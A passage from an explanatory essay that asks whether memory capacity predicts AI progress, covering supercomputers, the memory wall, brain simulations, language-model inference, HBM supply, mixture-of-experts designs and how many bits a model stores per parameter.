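Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, went into service in 2022. It has more than 9,000 nodes, each a separate computer with about a thousand gigabytes of memory, half of it ordinary DRAM and half HBM. The total is over 9 million gigabytes, nearly twice what Buttazzo said was needed, and Frontier reached it seven years before his predicted date. Engineers therefore met his requirement in 2022 if one counts supercomputers, but will not meet it until 2096 if one counts only desktops.

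Most of the difference is in how much money is spent. In the first half of 2026, TrendForce listed an 8-gigabyte laptop module at an average of $109, or about $14 per gigabyte. At that price, during a shortage, 5 million gigabytes cost $68 million, compared with $32 trillion in January 1980. In 2026, $200 buys about 15 gigabytes, which is what a typical computer has. The 70-year wait is how long it would take, at the recent rate of growth, for $200 to buy 5 million gigabytes. A government laboratory or an AI company can avoid that wait by spending more.

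The memory on AI chips supports the same conclusion. In a comparison of memory types, Ma and Patterson list the capacity of a stack of the newest HBM as 48 gigabytes. A chip with eight such stacks holds 384 gigabytes, and 13,000 of those chips hold about 5 million gigabytes. The largest AI data centres have many more chips than that.

One could object that 9,000 linked nodes are not a single computer, because each processor reaches the memory beside it quickly but has to reach the rest over a network, which takes more time and energy. For this reason, Dayo and colleagues argue against building huge memories shared by many processors. They also note that terabytes of DRAM cannot fit inside a chip's package. If the test were 5 million gigabytes right next to one processor, no machine would come close to passing.

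Requiring one machine to hold all the memory is stricter than Buttazzo's test, since he accepted that a network of computers might supply it. AI developers don't need a single machine either. Ma and Patterson explain that large language models have too many parameters for one chip, so companies already split a single model across several chips that exchange results as they work. The relevant machine for a forecast about AI is therefore the cluster, and clusters have passed Buttazzo's memory threshold.

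As far as anyone knows, Frontier did not become self-aware when it reached 5 million gigabytes of memory. This does not refute Buttazzo, who claimed only that this much memory was necessary. But existing machines already meet that requirement, so it can't be what is delaying a self-aware machine, and his figure no longer gives even an earliest future date for one.

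## Storing numbers and computing with them

Frontier has enough memory to hold the numbers for the simulated brain that Buttazzo described, but to run the network, processors also have to read those numbers, do arithmetic with them and write back the results. The speed of this work depends on parts of the machine other than its memory. Memory capacity was still a usable measure of a computer for about fifty years, because computers with more memory were also faster by about the same factor.

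### One byte for each instruction per second

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared computers' memory with their speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second. A medium-sized machine of 1980 had a million of each, a supercomputer of 1990 a billion, and the largest supercomputers of 1998 a trillion. Both quantities grew about a billionfold, but the ratio of memory to speed stayed at about one megabyte per MIPS, or one byte for each instruction per second.

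Dividing a computer's memory by its speed gives roughly the time it takes to run once through everything it holds. At one megabyte per MIPS, this time is one second. Moravec thought buyers kept the ratio there by asking whether their next dollar would do more good spent on speed or on memory. The first Macintosh, in 1984, had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, so its time was a quarter of a second. It seemed very fast but could run only small programs. Apple then sold machines of the same speed with half a megabyte, one megabyte and finally four. Their times were one, two and eight seconds, and Moravec called the last machine intolerably slow.

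He listed video processors and the controllers of fast aircraft as exceptions because they have many MIPS per megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras and data archives because they store a lot and compute little. The ratio therefore described general-purpose machines that people sat in front of.

Moravec also found a ratio of one megabyte per MIPS (million instructions per second) in the brain. He estimated the brain's speed from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which seems to detect edges and motion at a million points ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. For memory, he counted 100 trillion synapses at one byte each, or 100 million megabytes. The two figures match only because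 of how he chose to count. If the brain's memory is instead 125 megabytes, Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers, the brain would run through it in about a millionth of a second.

The pattern did hold for computers, which explains why a forecast based on memory could look reasonable in 2000. By Moravec's ratio, a machine with Buttazzo's 5 million gigabytes would also carry out 5 × 10^15 instructions per second, so a forecast of memory was implicitly a forecast of speed too.

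But the rule about the next dollar keeps the ratio constant only while memory and arithmetic get cheaper at the same rate. If arithmetic gets cheaper faster, sensible buyers end up with more arithmetic per byte.

### The memory wall

Computer scientists had noticed memory and processing speed diverging before Moravec wrote. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues trace the warnings back to 1990, and the term "memory wall" to a 1995 article by William Wulf and Sally McKee. Wulf and McKee's argument concerned how many bytes per second can move between memory and processor (bandwidth) and how long each request takes (delay). A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and very fast memory on the chip. If it performs one operation per clock cycle and finds the data it needs in the cache 80 per cent of the time, one operation in five has to wait for DRAM. If DRAM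 takes more than five cycles to deliver the data, it limits the overall speed, and a faster processor only spends more of its time waiting.

Gholami and colleagues compared how much the parts of AI servers had improved over 20 years. Peak computing speed rose 60,000-fold (3.0-fold every two years), DRAM bandwidth 100-fold (1.6-fold every two years), and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold (1.4-fold every two years). The ratio of peak computing speed to DRAM bandwidth therefore grew 600-fold.

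Those figures describe how fast memory delivers data, but Moravec's ratio concerns how much it holds. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, covers both, drawing on the specifications of 47 chips that researchers had used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 4 years, and memory bandwidth every 4.1. At those rates, the bytes of memory per operation per second halve about every five and a half years. The memory capacity of AI chips grew tenfold in about 13 years, nearly the same pace as that of ordinary personal computers since 1998.

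The size of the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth depends on what counts as an operation. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so chip designers have raised speeds by using shorter numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's H100 chip is about 15 times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, and 30 times faster on 8-bit ones. Ma and Patterson keep the format fixed and report that NVIDIA's chips became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth grew 17-fold. The gap therefore widened by a factor of less than five in ten years, whereas the figures of Gholami and colleagues imply a factor of about 24 per decade. Shorter numbers and specialised circuits probably account for much of the difference, but memory fell behind even in the more conservative comparison.

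NVIDIA's Rubin, which went on sale in 2026, shows how far the ratio has moved. It has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. NVIDIA lists a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 1,260 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 17.5 × 10^15 per chip. Wccftech gives the chip's speeds for longer number formats. The table also includes one node of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists the node with 576 gigabytes of memory and a peak of 120.6 × 10^12 operations per second.

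| Machine | Type of operation | Bytes of memory per operation per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's computers, up to 1998 | general instruction | about 1 |
| Rubin chip | 64-bit | 0.009 |
| LineShine node | 64-bit | 0.005 |
| Rubin chip | 32-bit | 0.002 |
| Rubin chip | 16-bit | 0.00007 |
| Rubin chip | 8-bit | 0.000016 |

The first row is only loosely comparable with the rest because MIPS counts every step of a program, including copying and comparing, while the other rows count only arithmetic. A single instruction on an AI chip can also set off many arithmetic operations at once, and an 8-bit multiplication is much less work than a 64-bit one. Still, the ratio has fallen more than a hundredfold even on 64-bit numbers, and by a factor of 10,000 or more on the short numbers that AI developers use.

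Moravec's one-second pass through memory also now has to be described by two quantities, the time a chip takes to read its memory and the number of operations it can perform per byte read. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second, so reading all 288 gigabytes takes 15 milliseconds. The chip can perform about 900 8-bit operations for every byte it reads. A program that performs fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic circuits partly idle.

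Moving data also takes a lot of energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from DRAM outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

### Simulated brains that run slowly

Neuroscientists have built programs much like the one Buttazzo had in mind, with a stored record for each neuron and synapse. Their results show that storing a network can be much easier than running it.

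In 2013 a Japanese and German team used the K computer, then one of the fastest machines in the world, to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. According to RIKEN's announcement, *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), 82,944 processors took 40 minutes to simulate one second of the network's activity, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. At that speed, a thought that takes a person one minute would take 40 hours, and an eight-hour working day would take more than two years.

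The network was about 1 per cent of the size of the brain's, yet it used about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of memory, a fifth of what Buttazzo estimated for the whole brain. Each synapse between excitatory neurons (those that make their targets more likely to fire) took 24 bytes, six times what Buttazzo allowed. Total memory use averaged nearly 100 bytes per synapse. The researchers connected the neurons at random and presented the run as a test of the technology, so no one expected the network to think.

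Ten years later Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses. They based the connections between brain regions on brain scans. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds at 30 times a second. Both runs held the same network in memory, but more frequent firing required more computation.

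They concluded that arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Each time a neuron fires, the program has to look up the neuron's synapses, whose targets are scattered across the machine, and send a message to every processor that holds one of those targets. Feng and colleagues measured this traffic in their own simulation. The average message was 357 bytes, which uses about 4 per cent of a network link's capacity, because links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes.

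Regular wiring makes brain tissue easier to simulate. Lu and colleagues list a 2019 simulation of a cat-sized cerebellum, a part of the brain with a simple, repeating layout. It had a billion neurons and ran slightly faster than real time. The speed of a simulated brain therefore depends on its wiring and activity as well as its size.

The 2026 simulation by Feng and colleagues has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but it stores hardly any of the synapses. Instead, whenever a neuron fires, the program regenerates the same targets and connection strengths for it, using a random-number generator with a fixed seed. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. On 18,432 nodes, the full program sustained 24.44 × 10^15 operations per second, about 1 per cent of the machine's peak. Epoch AI cites 5 to 20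 per cent of peak as usual for supercomputing work and 20 to 70 per cent for training AI models.

The recipe works because the strengths are random and never change. If a synapse had changed through learning, its strength would have to be stored. So having 100 trillion synapses doesn't mean this network contains much knowledge, and we can't reliably estimate its synapse count from the number of bytes it occupies.

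AI developers also save memory by doing more arithmetic, so the memory a program requires depends partly on how it is written. During training, a computer normally keeps the intermediate results of each layer because it needs them again to adjust the parameters. It can instead discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. Gholami and colleagues report that this can reduce memory use up to fivefold with 20 per cent more computation.

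### Reading the whole model for every word

The best argument for memory as a measure of AI comes from how language models produce text. A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, and Ma and Patterson note that this sets the minimum hardware for each model. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers. They just fit on one H100, an NVIDIA chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second.

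Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they write them one after another because each token depends on those before it. Llama 2 70B uses all of its parameters for every token. The chip's internal memory is far too small to keep them, so the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from HBM again each time:

70 gigabytes / 3,350 gigabytes per second = 0.021 seconds per token, or about 48 tokens per second.

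The arithmetic takes much less time. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 140 billion operations. At the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, these take 0.00007 seconds, about 0.3 per cent of the reading time. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would generate tokens no faster. Real systems fall short of both peaks, but the gap is large enough that reading still takes much longer than arithmetic.

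Engineers describe this limit with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh use throughout their review:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte).

The H100 needs to perform about 590 operations per byte fetched from memory to reach its peak speed, but generating text for one user takes only two. When the chip reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at once, so it can use each parameter for many tokens before fetching the next, and its speed is then usually limited by arithmetic. Training is similar in this respect.

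Gholami and colleagues measured the effect on an ordinary Intel processor with GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time, and BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once. The models have similar designs and need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 was significantly slower at every text length tested because it had to read its parameters repeatedly.

Companies that serve many users put much of the idle arithmetic capacity to use by batching, which means processing several users' texts at the same time. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every text in the batch. By the figures above, an H100 could generate text for about 300 users at once before the arithmetic took as long as reading the parameters, and each user would still get close to 48 tokens per second.

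Long before that point, the chip runs out of memory for the conversations themselves. To write the next token, a model consults all the earlier ones. For every earlier token, each layer of the network has computed a key, which helps it judge how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds what the token contributes. Software stores these in a key-value cache so that the chip does not have to compute them again. The cache's size is

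2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 stands for key and value, and a head is one of several sets of keys and values that each layer stores. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with 8 heads each, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token of conversation takes up 327,680 bytes. A conversation of 4,096 tokens takes up 1.3 gigabytes, and one of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, would take up 42.9 gigabytes.

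An H100 that holds the 70-gigabyte model has 10 gigabytes left, enough for seven conversations of 4,096 tokens. Two H100s that share the model have 90 gigabytes left, enough for 67. Batching doesn't reduce the load from the conversations' caches, because each user has a separate cache and the chip must read all of it for each new token. The table compares the H100 with Rubin on the same model. Its throughput figures are upper limits calculated from bandwidth alone.

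| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes per second | 19.2 terabytes per second |
| Tokens per second, one user, short text | 48 | 274 |
| Conversations of 4,096 tokens that fit | 7 | 162 |
| Tokens per second, all conversations together | 295 | 10,800 |

Rubin has 3.6 times the memory but room for 23 times as many conversations, because the model takes up the same 70 gigabytes on either chip. The extra room and the higher bandwidth together raise total output 37-fold. Memory is therefore very valuable to a company that sells access to a model. But the model's answers are no better on Rubin, because it is the same model on both chips.

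The size of the cache also doesn't follow the ability of the model. Patel and Singh calculate that the smallest Llama 2, with 6.7 billion parameters, needs a cache of 2.1 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens, which is more than the version ten times its size needs. The larger version needs less because, unlike the smaller one, it shares each set of keys and values among several parts of a layer.

### High-bandwidth memory as a bottleneck

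AI companies have responded to the memory wall by buying a lot of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component costs for AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 per cent at the start of 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. The share for logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13 to 14 per cent. If all the cost estimates are off by as much as Epoch AI considers plausible, memory's latest share could be from 54 to 73 per cent. These figures cover only the chips and their immediate parts, so memory's share of the cost of a whole data centre, including networks, cooling and buildings, is smaller.

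Buyers thus still weigh speed against memory, as Moravec described. They now spend nearly five dollars on memory for every dollar on arithmetic circuits, but get far fewer bytes per operation than buyers did in 1998, partly because HBM has become more expensive. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte rose by 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DRAM got cheaper until the shortage.

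HBM is also in short supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging, the step that joins memory and logic, as the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. HBM then became the main limit, and in the second half of 2025 the four American designers used nearly all of the world's supply. They used only about 11 per cent of the most advanced logic production, so they could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but making more HBM requires new factories. Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to last through 2027. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* described reported tests of NVIDIA's next chip with 192 or 256 gigabytes of memory. The company had earlier shown a version with a terabyte.

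Even so, the amount of HBM being shipped is enormous. The Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) puts Rubin shipments at more than 1,000 racks a month. With 72 chips to a rack, that is over 20 million gigabytes of HBM a month.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from five large designers shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second (range 68 to 75 million), and that the total has been growing 4.1-fold per year (range 4.0 to 4.5). It multiplied estimated sales of each chip by the chip's bandwidth. The total includes chips that have not yet been installed in a data centre and chips that have already worn out.

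Epoch AI calls total memory bandwidth a "rough proxy" for the world's capacity to serve AI models. Without batching, 70 million terabytes per second is enough to read a 70-gigabyte model a billion times a second, and so to generate a billion tokens a second. A badly trained model of the same size would generate tokens just as fast. A forecaster can therefore use bandwidth to estimate how widely people could use AI of a given quality, but needs other evidence to estimate the quality itself.

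Bandwidth does affect quality in one way. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which Ma and Patterson describe as a way to improve the answer. Faster memory lets a model write more reasoning in the time a user will wait, and more capacity lets it keep a longer chain in its cache. How much the extra reasoning helps depends on what the model learned in training.

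## What more stored parameters add to a model

In 2021, engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video-sharing company, tested a model with 100 trillion parameters, the number of synapses that a standard textbook gives for the human brain. The model predicted which advertisements people would click on. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes the software the engineers used, which Kuaishou had built to train its video recommendation models. Nearly all of the model's parameters were in a simple lookup table.

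### Brain-sized parameter counts

Engineers call this component an embedding table. It has one row for every user, video, topic or other item with an ID number. Each row is a short list of numbers (128 in the 100-trillion test), which training adjusts to help predict what people will do. Two videos that appeal to the same viewers may end up with similar rows. To make a prediction, the system looks up the few rows it needs, joins them and passes them to an ordinary neural network, which estimates the chance of a click.

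A service with twice as many users needs twice as many user rows in its table, but each prediction still reads only a few rows. Lian and colleagues point out that lookups in a larger table add almost no computation. The table can hold more than 99.99 per cent of a model's parameters. It can be 10^7 times larger than the network and still do only one ten-millionth as much computation.

The imbalance was extreme in the 100-trillion-parameter test. The engineers started with records of clicks on advertisements and added random IDs until the table was large enough. The network that did nearly all the computing had just 12 million parameters. With 128 numbers per row, the table had room for about 780 billion IDs, but the data had only 44 million records. Using every row once would have required nearly 18,000 different IDs per record, so most rows were probably never used in training. The system's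 processing speed held steady as the table grew from 6 trillion to 100 trillion parameters. The engineers reported accuracy only for smaller models, including the company's real video model, which had 2 trillion parameters in its table and 34 million in its network.

Companies have a reason to want large tables. Lian and colleagues write that each jump in size, from a Google model with 1 billion parameters in 2016 to a Facebook model with 12 trillion, brought significantly better recommendations. They add that losing even 0.1 per cent of accuracy might cost on the order of a million dollars in revenue.

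Much of a table's size can still be waste. Desai and Shrivastava (2022), in *The Trade-offs of Model Size in Large Recommendation Models*, compressed the tables of a standard benchmark model from 100 gigabytes to 10 megabytes, a factor of 10,000, with no loss of quality. Their model keeps one small array of numbers instead of a separate row for each ID. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns an ID into a seemingly random position, determines which stretches of the array make up that ID's row. Many IDs therefore share the same numbers, and training has to find values that work for all of them.

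Both versions reached the benchmark's target score of 0.8025, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. The small version needed about 4.5 times as many training steps, but each step took less than a quarter of the time because the whole model fitted on one chip. Total training time rose by only 4 per cent. Most of the 100 gigabytes therefore sped up learning per example rather than improving predictions. However, a version 100,000 times smaller missed the target. On a smaller dataset, whose original tables took up only 2 gigabytes, quality held up at a compression of 1,000 but fell at 10,000. Desai and Shrivastava argue that larger tables can be compressed more, but they did not test the tables of many terabytes that large companies use.

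In *BAGUALU*, Ma, He and colleagues (2022) presented software that trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters on China's New Generation Sunway supercomputer, at more than 10^18 operations per second. They also showed that the machine could handle 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain. In their summary, they give sizes and speeds but make no claim about what the larger model could do. The South China Morning Post nevertheless reported, in *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model*, that the machine had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain". To handle a model of that size, a machine only needs to fit the parameters in memory and run the training steps.

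### How a mixture of experts works

To find out what storage adds, researchers need to compare models that store different numbers of parameters but do the same amount of computing on the same data. They can build such models with a design called mixture of experts, which most of the largest language models now use.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes the result for each token separately. An ordinary (dense) model has one feed-forward block per layer, which processes every token. A mixture of experts has many such blocks per layer, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token.

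The router multiplies the list of numbers that represents the token by a table of its own parameters, which gives a score for every expert. It keeps the k highest scores, where k is often 2 or 8, and converts them into weights:

weight of expert i = e^(score i) / (sum of e^(score) over the chosen experts).

If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The layer runs only these two experts for this token and adds their outputs in those proportions. The router may pick other experts for the next token. The router and the experts are trained together, so nobody has to assign subjects to the experts.

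*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) gives approximate formulas for the parameters of such a model. For experts of one standard size, they are

total parameters = l × d² × (4 + 3n)

active parameters = l × d² × (4 + 3k).

Here l is the number of layers, n is the number of experts in each layer, and d is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. The 4 stands for attention, which every token uses. With 64 experts, of which the router picks two, the brackets come to 196 and 10, so the model stores almost 20 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token. Doubling the number of experts to 128 nearly doubles the memory the model needs but leaves the computation per token almost unchanged.

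### Phone books and shortest paths

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) used this design to study which abilities improve when a model stores more. It first considers a puzzle in which a model is given a list of direct flights and must decide whether a traveller can get from one particular city to another with exactly one change. The paper proves that a one-layer mixture of experts can solve this only if its width grows roughly in line with the number of cities, however many experts it has. The width is the length of the list of numbers into which the attention step must fit everything relevant about the flights before any expert receives it, and no expert can recover information that did not fit. A dense model whose width equals the number of cities can solve the puzzle.

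If the total number of parameters is fixed, adding experts makes a model narrower. A block's parameters grow with the square of its width, so a model with 64 experts can be only about an eighth as wide as a dense model of the same total size. With enough experts, the model becomes too narrow to solve a puzzle that the dense model can solve.

They proved the opposite for pure memorisation. Suppose a model must learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for a million random inputs, where each token in an input is a list of 100 numbers. If we ignore constant and logarithmic factors, a dense model needs about a million parameters and uses all of them for every input. A mixture of 100 experts also stores about a million parameters but uses only about 20,000 for each input, because the router sends each input to one expert, which has to store only a hundredth of the labels.

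Real models have many layers, so the team also trained 12-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the first, a model had to learn a phone book of between 100,000 and 3 million invented entries, each with a five-letter name and an eight-digit number. The researchers recorded the largest phone book for which the model gave at least 90 per cent of the numbers exactly right. This size depended on the total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. One mixture of experts with 42 million active parameters learned a larger phone book than a dense model with ten times as many active parameters. *MoRE* (2026) repeated the test with a design that has more parameters for the same computation per token, and its models memorised more entries at every size tried.

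The second task was to find the shortest route between two points in a network. The models trained on a million random networks and then had to find routes in new ones with 50 points each. Here extra experts made little difference. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters, which in this experiment meant the models' width.

Jelassi and colleagues trained 20-layer models on about 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics and gave them standard tests. On questions about facts, a mixture of experts did about as well as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, although far fewer of its parameters were active at a time. On common-sense questions and mathematics, it did worse than the dense model, and increasing the number of active parameters helped more than adding experts.

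The mixtures also showed signs of having memorised some of their mathematics. The researchers compared accuracy on 6,319 problems from the training data with accuracy on similar problems the models had never seen. In models with more than 159 million parameters, the gap was wider for mixtures of experts than for dense models.

In another comparison, among models that predicted ordinary text equally well, mixtures of experts scored higher than dense models on factual recall and about the same on reasoning. They also needed fewer active parameters to predict text that well. In these tests, adding experts improved reasoning, but less than it improved recall.

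### When more experts hurt

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and larger set of experiments in which too many experts did make reasoning worse. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer and were all trained on the same 125 billion tokens. Models with more experts predicted their training text better and answered more trivia questions correctly. Scores on school mathematics problems also rose at first, but fell past a certain number of experts. Programming tests showed a similar pattern.

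Scores rose after further training on mathematics problems, and also when the researchers let each model try a problem 128 times and took the most common answer. In both cases, the models with too many experts still scored lower than the others.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reasoning needs a lot of computation per token, which extra experts do not provide, and when the amount of text is fixed, adding experts leaves each one with less to train on. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 tokens of training text per stored parameter, and they expect the best number of experts to rise with more text. If they are right, part of the levelling-off in *Mixture of Parrots* came from a shortage of data and would shrink in a longer training run.

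The line between memory and reasoning is also less clear than these results suggest. Both teams used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, but Jelassi and colleagues counted it as a reasoning test and Nakamura and colleagues as a memory test.

A tight memory budget is another reason to limit the number of experts. Suppose the router picks one-eighth of the experts in each layer. By the formulas above, a model with 8 experts per layer uses 25 per cent of its parameters for each token, and one with 64 uses 14 per cent. If both fill the same memory, the 64-expert model does over 40 per cent less computing per token. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* reports that models with more experts performed worse in its tests, and links this to the reduction in computing.

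### Adding a lookup table to a language model

The strongest evidence that stored parameters can help with reasoning comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a table called Engram, which is similar to the embedding table of a recommendation system but has rows for short phrases instead of users and videos. At two of the model's 30 layers, the software uses a hash function to find the rows that match the latest two or three tokens, then adds their contents to the model's calculations. A learned gate reduces the contribution of any row that does not fit the context.

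The table shows percentage scores for four models, each trained on the same 262 billion tokens and using 3.8 billion parameters per token.

| | Dense | Experts | Experts and table | Experts and larger table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
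| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The first two columns suggest that extra storage helps with more than facts. The second model stores 6.5 times as many parameters as the first but does about the same amount of computing per token. Its trivia score is about 50% higher, and its score on competition mathematics is nearly twice as high. These results are consistent with *Mixture of Parrots*, which mainly found that a dense model of the same total size would reason better still. But a dense model with 26.7 billion parameters would need about seven times as much computing per token. For a company with spare memory and a fixed computing budget, the relevant comparison is with a small dense model.

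The third model has the same total size as the second, but Cheng and colleagues replaced 17 of its 72 selectable experts with a table of 5.7 billion parameters. They expected better recall of facts, and were surprised that reasoning improved even more. They think the table spares the early layers some routine work, which leaves the later layers more room for everything else. An ordinary model needs about six layers to work out that the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" refer to one particular person, and a table can supply this in one step. The fifth layer of the model with a table resembled the twelfth layer of the model without one, by one measure of similarity.

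Enlarging the table helped less. The fourth model has 12.8 billion more parameters than the third, all in the table. It scored about one point higher on trivia and two higher on school mathematics, but lower on programming. Cheng and colleagues suspect that it needed more training.

The researchers also varied how parameters were split between the experts and the table, keeping the total fixed. The models predicted text best with 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive parameters in the table. With too many in the table, the models got worse at tasks that depend on context, and the paper concludes that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime".

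The team switched off the table in a finished model to see what the table contributed. The model kept only 29 per cent of its trivia score, but between 81 and 93 per cent of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. These drops overstate how much the table matters, because the model had never trained without it. Still, the large difference between the two kinds of test suggests that most of the facts were in the table and the skill of reading was elsewhere.

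Stored parameters of this kind slow a model down very little. The tokens determine which rows are needed, so the software can fetch them early from a computer's ordinary DRAM instead of the scarce HBM beside the chip. When the team attached a table of 100 billion parameters to two smaller models, the models slowed down by less than 3 per cent. A developer could thus multiply a model's stored parameters by ten or more with very little loss of speed, and a forecaster who went by total parameters would record a huge advance.

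Models that use very different amounts of memory can get similar test scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports measurements of two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. One is a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and took up about 70 gigabytes. The other has 4 billion parameters and took up about 17 gigabytes. On 256 school mathematics problems they scored 93.75 and 92.58 per cent, a difference of three problems. The two models differ in more than size, and the problems were too easy to separate them well, so the comparison is a reason for caution in judging ability by memory use, not a measurement of what experts add.

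### How many bits a parameter holds

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information a model can store per parameter. They generated biographies of imaginary people with randomly chosen details, such as birthdays, because nobody knows exactly how much information ordinary text contains or how much of it a model could have guessed. They then trained models of many sizes on the biographies and calculated that the models had learned about 2 bits of these details per parameter.

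At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which researchers estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. According to *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), a summary of their work, that rate applies when each fact comes up about 1,000 times in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a separate estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, from 100 passes through the data.

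Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log2 2,048 = 11 bits and each sequence 704. A trained model predicts the sequences it has memorised, and a good predictor makes data easier to compress. The researchers therefore measured

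bits memorised = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the model's help.

Researchers trained models on larger and larger datasets. The number of bits each model memorised rose until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, could hold about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences.

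These figures depend on the data and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in small models trained to memorise random labels. Every such measurement is a lower bound, because a model might store more with a better training method.

A model's size in bytes is an even worse guide to its knowledge than its parameter count. Morris and colleagues found that storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised its capacity by only 9 per cent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that each parameter still held 2 bits of knowledge after they shortened it to 8 bits. By their figures, a gigabyte of 8-bit parameters can hold four times as much knowledge as a gigabyte of 32-bit ones.

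The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure what researchers recovered from working networks, so they are not comparable with the 4.7 bits per synapse from Bartol and colleagues. Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits for an adult's memories is a better match because it also came from tests of recall. At 2 bits per parameter, 500 million parameters can hold that much information, and a trillion can hold 2,000 times as much. If the gap between machines and people were a matter of stored knowledge, quite small models would already have closed it.

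### Memorising and generalising

A model can only memorise random sequences, but it can also learn general rules from real text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" The model may have memorised the 31-digit answer from its training data or learned to multiply, and the answer alone does not show which.

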